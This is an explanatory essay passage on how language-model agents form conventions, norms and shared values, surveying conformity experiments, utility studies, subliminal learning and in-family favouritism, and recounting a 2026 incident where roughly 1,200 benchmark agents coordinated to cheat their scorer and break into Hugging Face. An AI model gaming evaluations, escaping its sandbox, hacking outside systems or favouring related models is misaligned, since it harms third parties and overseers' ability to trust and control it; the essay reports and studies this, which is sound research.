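To see what full agreement takes, suppose everyone already has the same label. The next agent still picks the other one with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is roughly 1 in 400 when β is 3. A group of 50 will usually have no dissenters, while a group of 4,000 will have about ten at any time. Full agreement is likely only if the expected number of dissenters, N × e^(−2β) for N agents, is below about 1. This means that

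β > ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by calculating how much the majority fluctuates. The threshold is about 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, a larger group takes only slightly longer to agree. Below it, the expected time grows exponentially with the size of the group, so in practice a large group never agrees.

The threshold rises slowly as the group grows, but in most of these models the majority force also fell. A model's limit is the group size at which the two cross, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, so its limit is unknown.

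These limits depend on the demanding standard of full agreement. For many purposes, it would be enough for 997 of 1,000 agents to agree.

It's unclear why the majority force fell. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the decline to agents misreading the list. In its tests, agents recognised a 75-to-25 majority in a list of any length, but got worse at detecting narrow majorities as the list grew. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference when they gave models simple counting tasks of different lengths. Both findings could be right if models can count when asked to, but misjudge the majority when asked for an opinion.

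All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* with three newer models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly. The old limits may not apply to newer models, although a constant force would still fall below the threshold in a large enough group. These three models are fairly small or low-cost, so the results may be weak evidence about the strongest ones.

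### From convention to norm

In the naming game, an agent that picks an unusual letter loses 50 points, and so does its partner. The loss comes from the game's rules, not from another agent's decision to punish. A convention like this needs no enforcement because an agent that breaks it already hurts itself.

A norm is a rule of conduct that agents expect of one another and enforce by approval or sanction. Enforcement matters most when an agent can gain by breaking the rule. A fine can remove that temptation, as it did with contracts, but in that case software collected the fine automatically. A norm works only if other agents notice the offence and bother to punish it.

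In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues studied how a taboo affects what agents learn. Their agents were reinforcement learners rather than language models, and they foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had difficulty working out what had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was also taboo, meaning that other agents punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness and was easier to connect with the berry.

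An arbitrary rule can help a group by training its members to enforce a useful one. When Köster and colleagues added a second taboo, against a harmless berry, the agents did better overall because they got more practice at enforcing rules. They first learned to punish, then learned to comply once others were punishing.

The researchers wrote both taboos, so these agents learned to follow and enforce norms that people had given them. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built a system in which the content of the norm also arises from the agents' interactions. Every agent sees all the sanctions that agents impose on one another and uses this public record to train a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. Each agent also has a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproves of. If a few early punishments happen to target the same behaviour, other agents learn to disapprove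 of it and punish it too, which establishes a norm against it.

This process can produce useful norms, such as one against leaving the work to others, but agents can enforce a norm without knowing whether it is useful. They learn what the group punishes, which may be harmless. The designers still supply the agents' motivation to side with the group.

The naming game and the majority experiments contain no sanctions of this kind, so they are evidence about conventions rather than norms. Language-model agents could sanction one another at work in many ways. For example, an agent that reviews code could reject every contribution without tests. The agents that write the code might then start to include tests, even if no person had asked for them, and begin to reject untested code themselves.

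### From convention to value

A preference for the letter M is hardly a value. Several experiments have therefore used options that mean something.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the naming game with socially charged word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "straight" and "gay". They measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of different sizes.

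The groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one, as with Q and M. Most surprisingly, some groups reversed a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Groups built on different models could also settle on opposite words from nearly the same starting point. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups built on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those built on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

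Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents showed no initial preference between "White" and "African". Yet the chance that a group settled on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. A test on a small group could therefore miss a bias that would almost certainly appear in a large one.

These agents were only trying to choose the same label as their partner, so an agent that wrote "gay" to earn 100 points wasn't taking a position on anything. Flint and colleagues also distinguish this kind of bias from a conflict with human values.

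De Marzo and colleagues come closer to values in their study of newer models. They used 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all political or moral, such as rehabilitative against punitive justice, and tested nine models. As before, each agent saw what the others supported and chose a side, with no memory and no reward. The formula needs one more term:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The new term, h, is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. A leaning of 0.2 has the same effect as a 60-to-40 majority.

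Suppose β is 3 and the group is split 80 to 20 against the opinion that the model favours, so m is −0.6. If h is 0.2, an agent supports the favoured opinion only about 8% of the time, and the group stays on the other side. If h is 0.8, it does so about 77% of the time, and the group moves back. A group can get stuck on the side that its members disfavour if β is above 1 and the leaning is smaller than

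√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.43 when β is 3.

De Marzo and colleagues call such a group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could leave groups of Gemma 3 27B agents stuck in this state, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that moved back.

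For example, Gemma agents that started evenly divided on how to classify people by gender always settled on self-identification. When 90% of them started out favoring classification by biological sex, nearly every group stayed with that. On energy, they always settled on renewables, even when nearly all of them had started with fossil fuels. Groups using a smaller Llama model never stayed with the initial majority's view on the gender question, so the result depends on both the model and the topic.

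Changing the wording of the prompt could move a particular opinion pair across the boundary, though agents followed the majority under all five wordings. Committed agents could also push a group to the other side, and in cases where groups can get stuck, the group stayed there after the researchers removed the committed agents.

Agents can reach agreement without seeing a count of each other's opinions. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents discussed eight topics by exchanging written statements with their neighbours in a network. They usually reached a consensus, but its content depended on the topic and on biases in the model. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that follow-up work to the *Science Advances* study suggests models can also conform to incorrect answers.

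None of these experiments required agents to give anything up for their opinions. An agent could support punitive justice, for example, without having to punish anyone. The naming game does penalize agents, but for failing to match, so it rewards conformity. A stronger test would make the majority's option worse for the agent and check whether the agent still chose it.

### What conformity leaves open

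De Marzo and colleagues found that a group can keep a position for a long time, even though its individual agents can't. The agents have no memory, so each reads the list afresh every time, and the position lasts because the list is full of it. Without the list, an agent has only its model's original leaning. A value has to last, so no individual agent here has formed one.

If a hundred agents approve or reject loan applications and each copies the majority, they can harm applicants whether or not any agent's values have changed. But the remedy depends on whether they have. If the agents are only copying, hiding the other agents' votes might be enough, whereas an agent whose values had really changed would carry them into its next job.

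Copying the majority also doesn't give agents a shared goal. An agent that conforms has no obligation to the others and no reason to tell them if it learns that the majority is wrong. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks. Real cooperation would require agents to divide up work and sometimes resist a mistaken majority, and the experiment tested neither.

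Suppose the relief agents have all come to load children's medicine first, and we want to know whether they are doing more than conforming. An experimenter could move one agent to a new operation, with no record of what the others did, and arrange the task so that loading this medicine first adds flight time. If the agent still loads it first, and copies of the same model that never worked with the group don't, then the agent has probably brought a value with it from the group.

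## Do models already share values because they were trained alike?

Agents can share values before they exchange any messages, because they have a common origin. Suppose the NGO's agent and the logistics agent in the earthquake example run on the same language model. If we ask each one separately whether to fly out the injured or the uninjured first, they will probably give the same answer, although nobody gave them that priority for the operation and they never discussed it.

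Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict a huge amount of text (pre-training), then to follow instructions and behave as they want. Copies of one model share both stages. Models from different companies share only some of the text, so we would expect them to agree less.

### Turning choices into a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the values of 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers recorded how often each model chose each outcome. The researchers asked each question in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

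They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have average utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose x over y about 73% of the time, y over z about 73%, and x over z about 88%. We can therefore estimate the utilities from some pairs and check whether they predict the model's choices on others. If the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no set of utilities will fit well.

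The utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and cycles like the last one made up less than 1% of cases for the largest models. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI is unlikely to have intended either.

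Each model now has a list of 500 utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional to each other and −1 if they are exact opposites. More capable models had more similar lists, even when they came from different families (lines of models from the same developer).

Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text, but they didn't test this explanation. Developers also use similar methods in the second stage of training. Part of the trend may be a by-product of consistency, because two models with the same underlying preferences will produce less similar lists if they answer erratically.

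### How much do different models agree?

Later evidence also suggests that models agree on broad values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten frontier models, whatever their origin, gave very similar answers to a questionnaire about values and made similar choices in everyday scenarios, while people varied far more. The models' average scores on ten broad values correlated with those of 47 people, at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the scenarios. This fits the idea that models pick up their values from human writing. However, two models can rank the ten values identically and still disagree about a particular case.

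The second stage of training may make models' values diverge. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares three models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training made each model's values more concentrated but also shifted them in directions that differed between models.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the choice of model matters. Six models each rewrote their own prompts in nine separate runs, and the study checked the final prompts for keywords related to values such as curiosity, care and autonomy. The overlap between two prompts was the number of values they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. It averaged 0.587 for two prompts by the same model and 0.476 for two prompts by different models. This difference is far too large to be chance, but prompts by different models still shared many values.

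Models agree much less on some other questions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The models often disagreed even about which preferences were most likely. They stood in for survey respondents rather than reporting their own values, but the result shows that similar training doesn't guarantee similar answers.

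### What forced choices leave out

If a model really values something, its choices should still make sense when the options change slightly. For example, a model that prefers a new clinic to a new park should also prefer a better-equipped clinic to the same park. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, then compared the original and its six variants with 30 other outcomes. As the outcome gets better, the model should never become less likely to choose it.

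GPT-5.4 passed this test in only 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%, which casts doubt on the claim that larger models have more coherent values. Even a tiny dip at one of the seven steps counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5.4 chooses at random. But they do suggest that a utility function can fit a fixed list of outcomes well without helping much to predict choices between new ones.

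It's also unclear whether a model that prefers an outcome will do anything to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the measurement with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

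| Entry compared | Compared with | Share of comparisons won, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high | Sponsor funds one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | No such encouragement | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models could write better when urged to, but the chance to bring about an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't just ignoring the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

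Preferences might still affect a model's choices even if they don't affect its performance. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but the results for task performance were mixed. Influence over choices could be enough to help agents settle on a common goal. Two relief agents that both rank medicine above tents may readily agree to send medicine first, even if that preference doesn't make either of them plan the medicine flights more carefully.

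### Traits that pass between related models

A common origin can also make it easier for one model to pick up another's traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment went like this:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers.
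3. The researchers removed any output that contained anything except numbers.
4. They trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before. More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and had become harmful in other ways as a result. Students trained on lists of numbers it produced gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

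This worked only if the teacher and the student started from the same base model or from models with nearly the same parameters (internal settings). A student from a different model family could train on the same lists without picking up the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason, which applies when the teacher has changed only slightly from the common starting point. Call the change in its parameters Δₜ. This changes its outputs by about JΔₜ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, its own parameters change by

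Δₛ = aJᵀJΔₜ

where a is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two changes together:

Δₛ · Δₜ = a|JΔₜ|²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the lists contain only numbers. The argument doesn't work for a model that started with different parameters, because its J is different.

When Cloud and colleagues put the lists in the student's prompt instead of training on them, the student didn't acquire the preference. Agents that only exchange messages are therefore unlikely to influence one another this way. The danger arises when a developer trains new models on text written by related models, because checking the text for bad content may not be enough.

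### How models treat one another

Agents might also share a value if each cared about the others. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) calls this "welfare regard" and defines it as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for those others' sake and not because they are useful. People dispute whether language models have any welfare to protect, but models could behave as if they did.

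The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested five models in seven settings: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In four of the settings, the model had these roles:

| Role | What counted as regard | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager of an agent that gets insulting comments on its code | Comforting the agent, or reporting the reviewer | Claude gave comfort most often and Grok almost never. No model reported the reviewer in more than 10% of trials. |
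| Co-worker of an agent that can't get computing time | Giving up places in the queue | Grok gave up places most readily, though the models differed by only 17 points. |
| Peer of an agent stuck on a difficult proof | Offering comfort or help | Kimi gave comfort most often. Gemini offered practical help in 29% of sessions. |
| Researcher asked to build an experiment that might distress another model | Raising concerns, refusing, or adding protections | Claude voiced concern in 45% of cases and took protective action in 56%. Gemini did almost neither. |

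Agents also competed for resources in two of the other settings, and in the third, the model monitored a hostile conversation between two agents. Across all seven settings, Claude showed regard an average of 38% of the time, and the other models 27–32%.

Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own family. Claude showed regard for the other agent 48% of the time when that agent was a Claude model, and 36% of the time when it was not. Its preference appeared in five of the seven settings, but in the monitoring setting it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

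Cassel and colleagues then switched the labels in one of the resource settings. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when it was labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but to the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when it was labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a clear effect, but the actual model had no significant effect. Claude rarely gave the label as a reason. It usually cited maximising efficiency when it gave resources to an agent labelled as Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it kept resources from other agents.

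Claude's regard for other agents also depended heavily on the job described in its prompt. In another setting, it gave as much as the test allowed when the prompt made it responsible for all the agents' results, but almost nothing when the prompt told it to look after its own service.

Cassel and colleagues therefore stress that they measured only *apparent* regard. A model that comforts another agent may be imitating human manners, avoiding anything that resembles harm, or applying its general habit of being helpful. Claude helped more when the other agent expressed more distress and when Claude had to give up less to help. We would expect this if Claude really cared, but imitation could produce the same patterns.

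The same caution applies to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, in which Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) report that every model they tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Potter responded to critics by saying that "peer-preservation" describes the outcome and doesn't imply an intrinsic motive.

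### Cooperating with a lookalike

Agents may also cooperate with similar agents purely out of self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma from the contracts example, defecting gives you a better result whatever the other agent does. But if your opponent is an exact copy of you in the same situation, it will probably do whatever you do, so you might expect −1 from cooperating and −2 from defecting.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend this reasoning to agents that are only partly alike. Suppose both agents plan to defect. If one considers switching to cooperation, let b be the probability that the other switches too. The first agent gets −1 if the other switches and −3 if it doesn't, so it can expect

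b(−1) + (1 − b)(−3) = 2b − 3

This is better than −2 whenever b is above ½. With b at 0.8, for instance, the agent expects −1.4.

This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. If only the effects of an agent's own choice should count, the agent should defect even against a near-perfect copy of itself.

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they supposedly were to the other player in a game. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. As the similarity score rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, most of them switching at scores of 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but stopped cooperating as the score approached 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about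 their own payoffs and rarely about the total for both players.

The models were bad at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses. Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were. Different models often gave different answers to a test of difficult academic questions, and they almost always defected when the researchers calculated similarity from those answers. When the models instead rated their similarity after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they cooperated enough to achieve about 62% of the possible gain.

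Like Claude in the experiment with labels, these models responded to what they were told about another agent, whether or not it was true. An agent could exploit this by claiming to be a relative.

### How far a common origin can replace agreement

A common origin can make it easier for agents to form a shared goal. An agent that knows its partner is a copy of itself can predict fairly well what the partner will accept, and two agents with similar priorities have less to negotiate. If both tend to be helpful, one may warn the other about a closed road without having promised to.

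But identical values can lead to conflict when they refer to the agent itself. If two copies each value their own wellbeing above other agents', they have the same utility function, but each wants a different agent to benefit. Copies can also conflict because of their instructions. The three Claude agents that each had to rewrite the same program in a different language sabotaged one another, even though they were copies of a single model.

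Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If all four relief agents run on one model and all judge a damaged runway to be safe, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to four. They might have agreed without communicating, so their agreement isn't evidence that they formed a value together.

Models from different families will probably agree on broad priorities, such as saving lives before cutting costs. They are less likely to agree on details, and some may favour models from their own family. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers more credit to customers with Claude agents than to those with GPT agents. In the relief operation, an agent might share fuel more readily with a partner from its own family. The organisations could set the terms for sharing fuel in advance, and hide from each agent which models the others run on.

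## What happened when agents with separate tasks took up a common aim?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone found one another and began to work together. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own isolated computing environment. The ones that made contact cheated on the evaluation and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

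*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

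### From separate tasks to one aim

At the start, each agent's goal was to pass its own task, and no agent's success depended on another's. But many of the tasks were impossible (30–40%, the benchmark's developers estimate), because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to exploit.

One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in a shared system, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on this improvised board. By July 13, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

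In the first hours, most of the agents looked for valid solutions together. They also soon found a way to get the answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and took it to mean that an automated scorer would check each agent's record and fail any agent that had got its answer improperly. Agents with quite different tasks now had the same problem, and by July 10 most messages were about how to make the scorer accept a cheat.

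The agents settled on this aim themselves while they were running, as a means of passing their assigned tasks, and none of them had the authority to revise it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks. Like the relief agents' plan to keep the hub fuelled, the aim was a goal the agents formed in addition to one they had been given.

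The aim also rested on the false belief that OpenAI was using a scorer that read the records. The agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. They seem to have shared this belief, so even the duty to inform one another that comes with a joint persistent goal wouldn't have corrected it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the work on the scorer, because some agents hoped that data stored there would show how the scoring worked. On July 11, after one agent had an early success, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly. About 700 agents took part altogether.

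### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. This agent had a much larger computing budget, so PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes. The work then no longer depended on the agent that had started it.

The successor decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many of the agents that accepted them passed parts on to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originally came from the successor. Nobody had appointed it leader, and it probably became one because it had the notes and plenty of time, and because other agents did what it asked.

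The agents also developed rules to avoid spoiling one another's work. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, post HOLD to make the others wait, or VETO a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner, B, wasn't responding. A teammate, D, had a copy but wasn't supposed to change the shared version. D recalled that another agent had once waited before acting in an emergency. D announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

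The rules didn't always work this well. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a hold.

A veto could also stop something harmful. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. It would have sent the email from a computer that the agents had hacked. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea.

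Holds and vetoes are closer to norms than anything in the naming game, because an agent can gain by ignoring them. But Wijk and colleagues describe complaints and attempted corrections rather than punishments, so it's unclear why agents complied. They may have done so only because they expected the work to fail otherwise.

The agents also formed ordinary conventions. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. A few hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently and invited replies, and the practice spread. On the last day, after some agents had posted under others' names, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

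### Why agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. They used AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons each of the 100 gave in its reasoning. Each of the 100 could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
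| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Only about a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others. But the most common reason, getting information about the scorer, fits a selfish aim and a collective one equally well, because that information would have helped everyone on the board, including the agent that found it. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that even if it found nothing for its own task, it had a large budget and could help the "broader ecosystem".

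These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did most of the analysis. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They noticed no cases of it lying, but aren't confident they would have.

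OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some background on how it trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Agents often recognised that they were doing something they weren't supposed to. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another called the attack malicious and refused to join. For ethical reasons, a third avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using its stolen access. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

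### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments could make an agent fail its task or end its run early, so the coordinators looked for volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left, and had other agents recruit them. Agents that had already seen an improperly obtained answer were also popular candidates. They considered themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next.

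One poisoned agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment because "We should obey collective", then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its instinct was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have run the experiment, though the investigators aren't certain.

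An agent whose name began with EARLY had a very large budget left and worried about losing its chance. The others told it to sacrifice itself immediately, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine what happened next. A third agent received permission for an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". It decided to go ahead, reasoning that it had no way to repair its own chances.

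Some of these agents probably ended their own runs. Agent 53927, which had little budget left, tried a dangerous test at another agent's urging and promised to report back. Its record ends right after the test, and within minutes other agents were posting warnings not to repeat it. In a different series of tests, several volunteers went silent at about the same time. Seven agents stopped running in one five-minute period, more than in any other for many hours before or after, but the investigators didn't confirm that the tests were the cause.

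Agent 49903 had proposed one of the risky experiments, and several agents near the end of their budgets had tried it. But when its own turn came, Agent 49903 cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting. It was already fairly confident in its answer, and it estimated that the experiment had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its result and less than a 5% chance of being useful.

How much the sacrifices show depends on what the agents thought they were giving up. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing if it carries on, and no chance if it runs an experiment. The experiment would give 200 other agents an extra 1% chance each, or two extra passes on average. If the agent cares w times as much about another agent's pass as about its own, it should volunteer when

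2w > p

If p is 0.02, any w above 0.01 is enough, but if p is 0.5, w has to be above 0.25. So an agent that thinks it is poisoned needs to care only a little about the others to volunteer.

Even an agent with no chance of passing still needs some reason to volunteer, because it would gain nothing by doing so if it cared only about its own result. In one case, the agent hadn't given up on its own task. It thought its solution might succeed, but set up a way to send information back to the others after it had finished, noting that this would be useless to itself. This seems better evidence of concern for others, although the agent doesn't mention the risk in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote.

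### Separate goals, pooled for convenience

The simplest explanation is that each agent wanted to pass its own task and found the others useful. This fits both the 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer and 49903. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly interprets the agents as caring only about satisfying their grader.

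If this were the whole explanation, we would expect some agents to take information without contributing any, like the selfish agents in Cleanup that leave cleaning the river to others. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any such free-riding, though they found that agents preferred work that would help with their own task, and that a small fraction stayed focused on that task.

In most cases, agents gave away their discoveries without any clear benefit to themselves. The investigators found a few trades, such as one agent offering to help protect another's work if it did the same, but these were very rare. Posting a message takes little effort, so sharing discoveries could be a weak sign of concern for others. The risky experiments are harder to explain as mere convenience.

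### A shared goal in the full sense

Some of the agents on the board behaved as if they were answerable to one another. When one discovered that its stolen access no longer worked, it reasoned that it no longer needed the board but should tell the others anyway, and it did. Agents also apologised for false alarms they had accidentally caused.

KAM1196A's case goes further. Another agent rebuked KAM1196A for not keeping its promise, and KAM1196A treated the promise as a reason to act, much as in Gilbert's joint commitment. D looked for a way to act that its teammate B could accept, which also makes sense if D felt answerable to B.

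These examples involve agents that had made promises or worked in small teams. The 1,200 agents probably didn't all share a goal in this sense. Many joined without any agreement, and often took up a role without thinking much about it. Anyone could post under any name, so they also had reason to doubt who they were dealing with, which makes mutual belief difficult. The successor of PHASEONE10841 seemed to lose interest in the attack once the attack stopped looking useful for the successor's own plans, though its record ends soon afterwards.

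Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals. Mother Jones quotes David Rein, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, as calling the agents a "complex mini-society". But a society can have leaders and rules without all its members sharing one goal.

*Liquid intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether we should think of the agents as separate at all. It offers the unproven hypothesis that training gives models little reason to distinguish themselves from others, so an agent may treat another agent's text as part of its own work. The "collective" would then be a single, fragmentary agent. This would help explain why agents so readily understood each other's cryptic messages, though Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may just have had a lot in common, as copies of the same or similar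 models with similar tasks. The agents could tell themselves apart when it mattered, since they chose separate names and weighed their own budgets against what others would gain.

### Habits from training

The agents may also have learned to cooperate during training. OpenAI reported that the main model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", according to CyberScoop. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may therefore have treated requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the incident.

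Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University who studies cooperation and solidarity, offers three possible explanations for the sacrifices, as reported in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026):

- Sycophancy. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so they may give in when other agents keep pressing them.
- Human writing. Models learn from countless texts in which people cooperate and sacrifice themselves for others.
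- Multi-agent reinforcement learning. If training rewards agents for a shared objective, one agent's loss can be worthwhile for the group.

Rubin stresses that these are only hypotheses. Sycophancy fits KAM1196A and EARLY, which both hesitated and then yielded to pressure. It fits less well with the agent that vetoed the email, or with agents that offered help unasked. The influence of human writing is hard to test because it could explain nearly anything. People also write about cheats and deserters, so it could have explained the agents abandoning each other too.

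The third hypothesis fits what OpenAI has said about training for collaboration, and could explain why the agents didn't free-ride. But "collaboration" could mean many things, and OpenAI hasn't made public whether it rewarded the model for a group's success. If it did, the agents may have learned to act as if they still had a common reward, even though OpenAI was testing each of them separately.

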